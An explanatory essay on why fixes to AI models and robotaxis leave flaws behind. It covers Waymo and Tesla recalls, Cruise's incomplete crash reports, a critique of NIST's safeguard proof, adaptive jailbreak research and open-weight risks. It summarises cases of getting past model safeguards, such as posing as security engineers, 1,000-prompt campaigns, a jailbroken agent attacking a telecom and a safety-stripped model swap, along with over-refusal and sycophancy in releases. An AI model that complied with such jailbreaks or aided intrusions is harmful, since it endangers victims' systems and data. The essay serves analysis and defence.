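Austin's own figures are also too small to show whether the fix worked. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks up to 20 November, or roughly one and a half a week. It recorded five more by the middle of January, which is one a week if we leave out about three weeks of holidays. At the earlier pace we would expect about seven violations in those five school weeks, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer, so the drop could easily be luck. If Waymo had more cars in Austin by then, the improvement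 per car could also be larger than these figures show.

Waymo's months without a citation could be stronger evidence. If its cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week in the roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November, and every violation led to a citation, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below 3 in 40,000, or less than one violation per 13,000 buses. But it is doubtful that every violation led to a citation, because a district can cite only the violations it detects. Austin missed Waymo's violations until it reviewed its recordings. A city whose buses have no cameras could record no violations even if the cars were committing them.

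Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds by January, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. We can't tell whether that is good without knowing what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million such violations by all drivers, which shows only that human drivers break this law very often. Waymo told NHTSA that it had reviewed human rates before deciding on the recall, but did not include them in the filing.

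Pickford instead compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the people cited in the first half of the school year did not get another citation, while Waymo kept getting them. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because one driver meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does. But it is fair to expect more from Waymo's response, because a company can correct every car at once, while a citation affects only one person's driving.

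Even a good rate would not fully answer NHTSA's question. If a car passes a bus because an agent gave it a wrong answer, the recall remedy may have fully fixed the defect that Waymo described, but children at the bus stop are still in danger. NHTSA must sort the later incidents by cause before it can say whether Waymo needs to repair the old remedy or file a recall for a different defect.

### Waymo's collisions with trucks, poles and gates

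The school-bus recall was Waymo's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The earlier ones dealt with low-speed collisions.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the cars' software incorrectly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024, after it had updated them. In May 2024, another Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. The software's estimate of the damage from hitting a pole was too low, and Waymo recalled 672 vehicles the next month to correct this and improve its maps.

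Waymo's recall of May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles that might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had identified 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had included the correction in a November 2024 software release, so the cars had been running it for months when the recall became public. NHTSA opened an inquiry into these collisions in May 2024 and closed it in July 2025, after the recalls.

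A closed inquiry is some evidence that a fix worked, since NHTSA could have opened a recall query instead. This kind of repair is also easier to check, because a pole or a gate stays in place and engineers can easily restage the collision. Recreating a busy street with a school bus, children and an agent in another state is much harder.

### Limiting where the cars may drive

Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 began before it had a finished remedy. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described one of the defects: on faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but still drive into the water. Until it could correct the software, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Every affected car had these temporary measures by 20 April, and the company filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo still had to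 describe the permanent remedy in an amended report.

In June Waymo filed a recall because its cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid such zones. The Albanian news site Albeu reported in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, after cars had entered closed sections. If the report is accurate, the regulator did not consider Waymo's own measures sufficient.

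A car that stays off the freeway cannot drive into a freeway construction zone, however poor its software is. But the limit makes the service less useful, as switching off a chat assistant's tools does. Austin had requested this kind of limit when it asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Those hours include both rush hours, so the loss to Waymo would have been considerable. But the company could have accepted a narrower limit, such as avoiding streets with scheduled bus stops at those times, until a few weeks without violations had given the district some reason to trust the update.

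### Cruise: the missing part of the crash report

Regulators can judge a fix only if the company tells them what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

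Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a minor collision to keep the road clear. In this crash, the software misjudged the collision as one after which the car should move. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. For anyone looking for a defect in the car, that was the most important fact, because the human driver had caused the first impact but the robotaxi had done the dragging by itself. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging.

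In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision. Two months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

We don't know how well the fix would have worked in normal service. Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road before the recall, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed carrying passengers without a driver. The lack of further draggings is therefore almost no evidence that the new software worked.

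### Tesla: a remedy that drivers could switch off

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to stay attentive and ready to take over. NHTSA investigated crashes in which drivers had apparently stopped paying attention, and found that the system did too little to prevent this. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The software update made the warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent and added checks when a driver switched on the steering function. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could temporarily lose access to that function.

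NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query into the update, because updated cars were still crashing and the agency's first tests of the update had raised concerns. It soon listed 20 crashes of updated cars.

We can't tell from twenty crashes among two million cars whether the update helped, for the same reason we can't tell from Waymo's violations. We would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, and how attentive they were.

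NHTSA also objected to the remedy's design, and that objection does not depend on a crash rate. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily turn that part off again. The drivers who most need such a safeguard are probably among the least likely to leave it on. Waymo does not have this problem, because passengers cannot decline updates to a robotaxi.

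## Why fixing known flaws leaves others

Waymo corrected the defect it had described to NHTSA, but its cars went on passing stopped school buses, at least once for a different reason. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute found new ones in every round. More careful work might have prevented some of these failures. There are also general reasons to expect a repaired system to still have flaws, and at least one of those reasons may be permanent.

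### A proof about safeguards

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, adapted a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules, and "it's just a matter of finding it".

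Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from these premises:

- Every decision an AI system makes is a computation.
- The system's operator has a policy that forbids some prompts and allows the rest.
- A "checker" enforces the policy. It represents all the safeguards together, and it accepts a statement as true only if it can verify a proof of it.
- Prompts can be of any length, and computing power is unlimited.
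- Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.

The proof then takes five steps:

1. Choose a large number n. For each forbidden prompt, consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. Only a finite number of programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
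3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker verifies the statement.
4. This program is short. It contains the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If n is 1,000,000 and the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would need more than 1,000,000 bits according to the checker, yet a program of 10,020 bits would just have produced it. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

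The argument closely follows one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The truth that the checker cannot prove is about how short a program can be, not whether a prompt is harmful. The argument therefore doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. Real classifiers also block prompts that look harmful, without proof that they are.

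Vassilev's theorem cannot show that every set of safeguards can be bypassed, because it also applies to some that cannot be. If the bookshop's assistant refused every message, its checker would still be unable to prove those statements about program length, but no customer could get the assistant to reveal an ending. The same is true of an assistant that answers only 200 approved questions about prices and opening hours.

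Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. This limit makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so a complete list could exist in principle. Nobody could write it, since there are about 10^143 possible texts of just 100 characters, even using only 26 letters and the space. The proof of the second theorem also has a gap when short programs can output every forbidden prompt, because the statement about program length is then false for all of them. Vassilev counts the checker's inability to prove the statement as confirming the theorem, but a checker should not be able to prove a false statement.

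His informal argument is more convincing. Someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use may be a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three use the same wording, a safeguard that relies only on the text has to allow all their requests or block them all. People can write ambiguous requests like this in endless ways, so an operator can't write a rule for every one.

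This version depends on the system being useful, which the proof leaves out. Millière (2023) argued in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that language models' vulnerability to hostile prompts is hard to remove "without severely undermining their capabilities". Other researchers have looked for a stricter proof. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work on why filtering may take an impractical amount of computing.

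### Making attacks expensive

Safeguards can still help despite Vassilev's proof, because it does not identify which prompt will get past them. He also points out that a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against new ones. NIST recommends that companies constantly search for new attacks, update their safeguards and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which a company can do without fixing every flaw.

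Some attackers seem to avoid well-protected models. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports a finding by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese hackers favour models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they are cheap to run, fairly capable and weakly protected. The firm's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Western models were "highly sought-after" but took much more effort to bypass. But CybersecAsia reports that one group, after breaking into a Taiwanese technology company, got past the safeguards of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code by posing as security engineers.

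It is hard to tell how much safeguards influence an attacker's choice of AI system. In the summer of 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker known as knaithe who mainly used DeepSeek. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes this to refusals by Western systems. But Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports only limited traces of Western tools on his server, which Unit 42 thought were consistent with trying products to see which he preferred. He may have chosen DeepSeek for its price instead.

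The effort an attack takes also has to be high compared with what the attacker can gain. For about a month from December 2025, someone used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. Getting past its safeguards took more than 1,000 prompts, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers" (2026). That is about 33 prompts a day, which one person could easily type.

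Gambit Security, the company that uncovered the campaign, says the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. If Gambit is right, it took only 1,000 prompts to steal that much data. Mexico's tax authority found no evidence of a breach, and several other agencies also said they had detected none, according to Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026).

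### Tests that use old attacks

A company that wants to make its system harder to attack has to measure how hard it is, and a fixed set of old attacks is a poor way to do so. The set contains prompts that worked on earlier models, and the company may have designed its defence with those prompts in mind. A real attacker will keep changing the prompt until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past them all, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

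The researchers wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten at all, so they assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop people with less money or patience. But the gap between near zero and 90% is too large for a company to rely on the lower figure.

Large developers now test their systems against attackers that adapt, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red and the outsiders Anthropic has paid to attack its classifiers. OpenAI also kept some attacks out of GPT-5.6's training to use as tests, and in the hardest of these tests almost half of the attacks worked.

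Tests in which the attacks change are more realistic than fixed tests, but their results are harder to compare. If attackers succeed 10% of the time against both this year's model and last year's, the models may be equally weak, or the new model may be stronger and the attackers more skilled. A developer needs some fixed tests to tell which is true.

### Updates that undo repairs

Fixed tests are also the best way to find out whether an update has brought back an old flaw. In a regression test, the developer records every past failure along with the correct result, runs all these cases on the old and new versions, and investigates any where the new version does worse. OpenAI did this with earlier jailbreaks before it released GPT-6 Astra.

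Language models need such tests because training spreads a repair across a model's parameters, and the next round of training changes many of the same parameters. Training a model to write better code may therefore cause it to answer some requests it learned to refuse months earlier. In ordinary software, by contrast, an engineer can often find the lines that fixed a bug and check that nobody has changed them.

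The tests also need many runs. Suppose a stored jailbreak worked in 1% of runs before an update and works in 2% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 runs on each version. For 500 stored jailbreaks, that is 2.3 million runs across both versions. Measuring only the average success rate of all 500 takes far fewer runs, but it can hide a serious failure. If one jailbreak goes from never working to always working, the average rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

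A model can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping its capabilities. On 8 November 2026, an intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that the company Prime Intellect was running for its customers with a version altered to stop refusing such requests. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the replacement refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks, while its scores on two capability tests stayed the same. An ordinary update with the same fault would also have passed those two tests. Sending a few forbidden requests to the live product every hour might have exposed the change on the first morning.

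Ordinary updates can also introduce flaws. Waymo's August 2025 release made some cars drive on when they should have waited for a school bus, and GPT-6 Astra refused more harmless biology requests than its predecessor. A collection of past failures might not have included either problem, so developers also have to look for new ones after each update.

If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this also brings back any flaws the update had fixed. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits how many people are affected, provided the developer measures the right things during the trial.

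### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can restore or repair only the copies of a model that it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run, so an update reaches only people who choose to install it. DeepSeek released new weights for V4.1 Flash in October 2026, a month after the first set. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, recommends the newer weights but lists both versions, and the same command runs either.

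People who run their own copy of a model can leave out the classifiers, monitoring and account rules. They can also remove the safety training, as someone had done with the replacement model at Prime Intellect.

In November 2026 Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, reported that a jailbroken DeepSeek model had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear had found the attacker's unprotected working folder, which contained records of more than 70 sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* notes that these records contained no refusals from the model.

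The operator mostly set targets and checked progress, with messages as short as "Go on". The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV quotes Anna Pham, who founded Malbear, as saying that the agent did exactly what its operator had set it up to do. She does not regard this as a case of an AI system escaping control. She thinks the agent achieved more in two weeks than the operator could have done alone.

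The records show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, and the agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records. It is unclear whether any victim confirmed these claims, how much data left the victims' systems, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. It is also unclear whether the attacker had downloaded the model or was using it through an online service. The provider of a service could have taken two steps that nobody could take with a private copy. It could have closed the account, as Anthropic did after the attacks in Mexico, and it could have used examples of the malicious activity to train its model, as Anthropic says it does with Claude.

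Until recently, the limited abilities of such models offered some protection. When knaithe let his DeepSeek agent choose and attack targets by itself, none of the attacks succeeded. In one session it found 84 exposed servers, decided that only one looked vulnerable, and failed to break into it. He did better by hand, succeeding against three of more than 460 systems. The November case suggests that such agents can now get much further, although the targets and set-ups differed.

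The price of running a model can also deter attackers. TeamT5 had seen no attacks that used Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thought hackers found it too expensive. Price will deter fewer attackers if computing gets cheaper or smaller models get better.

Owners of the systems under attack can do more, even if nobody can repair every copy of the model. The agent in the November case entered the telecommunications company through a flaw in Cisco software that Cisco had fixed in August, so the company had apparently not installed the fix in time. The agent then used flaws with catalogue numbers from 2013 and 2020. If the company had kept its software up to date, it would have closed at least the first route.

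Open weights also help safety research. Much of the work on how jailbreaks suppress a model's internal refusal signals required access to those signals, and outsiders can usually get that access only if they can download the model. This is a reason to publish some models, but it doesn't make it easier to withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

### Flaws that nobody looks for or reports

Flaws can also remain because testers never looked for them. Anthropic's crowdworkers did not try to get harmful code from its models in 2022, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update. A report may therefore list few flaws because the product is safe or because the testers didn't search widely enough.

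Comparing two independent searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 25, and ten of them are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make about 50. Together the teams have found 35, so about 15 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams looked in the same places, as they may if both started from the same published attacks. Someone also has to see both lists, which is difficult when each team has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

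Finding a flaw does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that even FAR.AI, which tests many leading models before their release, gets uneven results. They say developers listen but set their own timetables and don't promise to act. This account comes from one organisation with an interest in the matter, and readers can't tell from it how many flaws remain. SpaceXAI has been silent about Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, so outsiders also can't tell whether the company ignored the report or quietly fixed the problem.

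Gleave and Barton-Cooper think a company's openness depends more on outside pressure than on danger. That would explain why Anthropic's terms are much freer for Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks than for those that help with weapons, and the timing is consistent with this explanation. However, a leaked weapons jailbreak could also do more lasting damage, which would justify stricter rules at least until the flaw is fixed.

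The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in the summer of 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. One weakness behind a C+ is "little external input". These grades measure how companies look for risks, so they are only indirect evidence of unreported flaws.

Developers have good reasons to be selective, since they can't fix every flaw at once and publishing a prompt can help attackers. But they could publish how many reports they receive, how many lead to fixes and how long the fixes take without revealing any prompts. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about such flaws, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the public to know how much they use that agreement.

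Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

### The same limits on the road

Self-driving cars seldom face an opponent who adapts, though some people do alter road signs. Waymo has taught its cars to avoid utility poles, and the poles don't change in response, so a successful retest on a closed track is better evidence that a flaw is fixed than the failure of an old jailbreak is. But engineers cannot list every traffic situation, just as developers cannot list every prompt, and both can also be ambiguous. Someone raising a hand at the kerb may be telling the car to stop or greeting a person across the road.

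Updates pose much the same risk in both kinds of system, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed. Copies beyond the company's control are a much smaller problem for robotaxis, because the operator can update every car or take it off the road. Tesla's recall was more like an update to an open-weight model, because drivers could turn off part of the fix.

US law requires companies to report crashes involving their cars, but no comparable US rule covers jailbreaks. The crash requirement does not cover near misses, so a company can still keep quiet about some of the dangerous mistakes its cars make.
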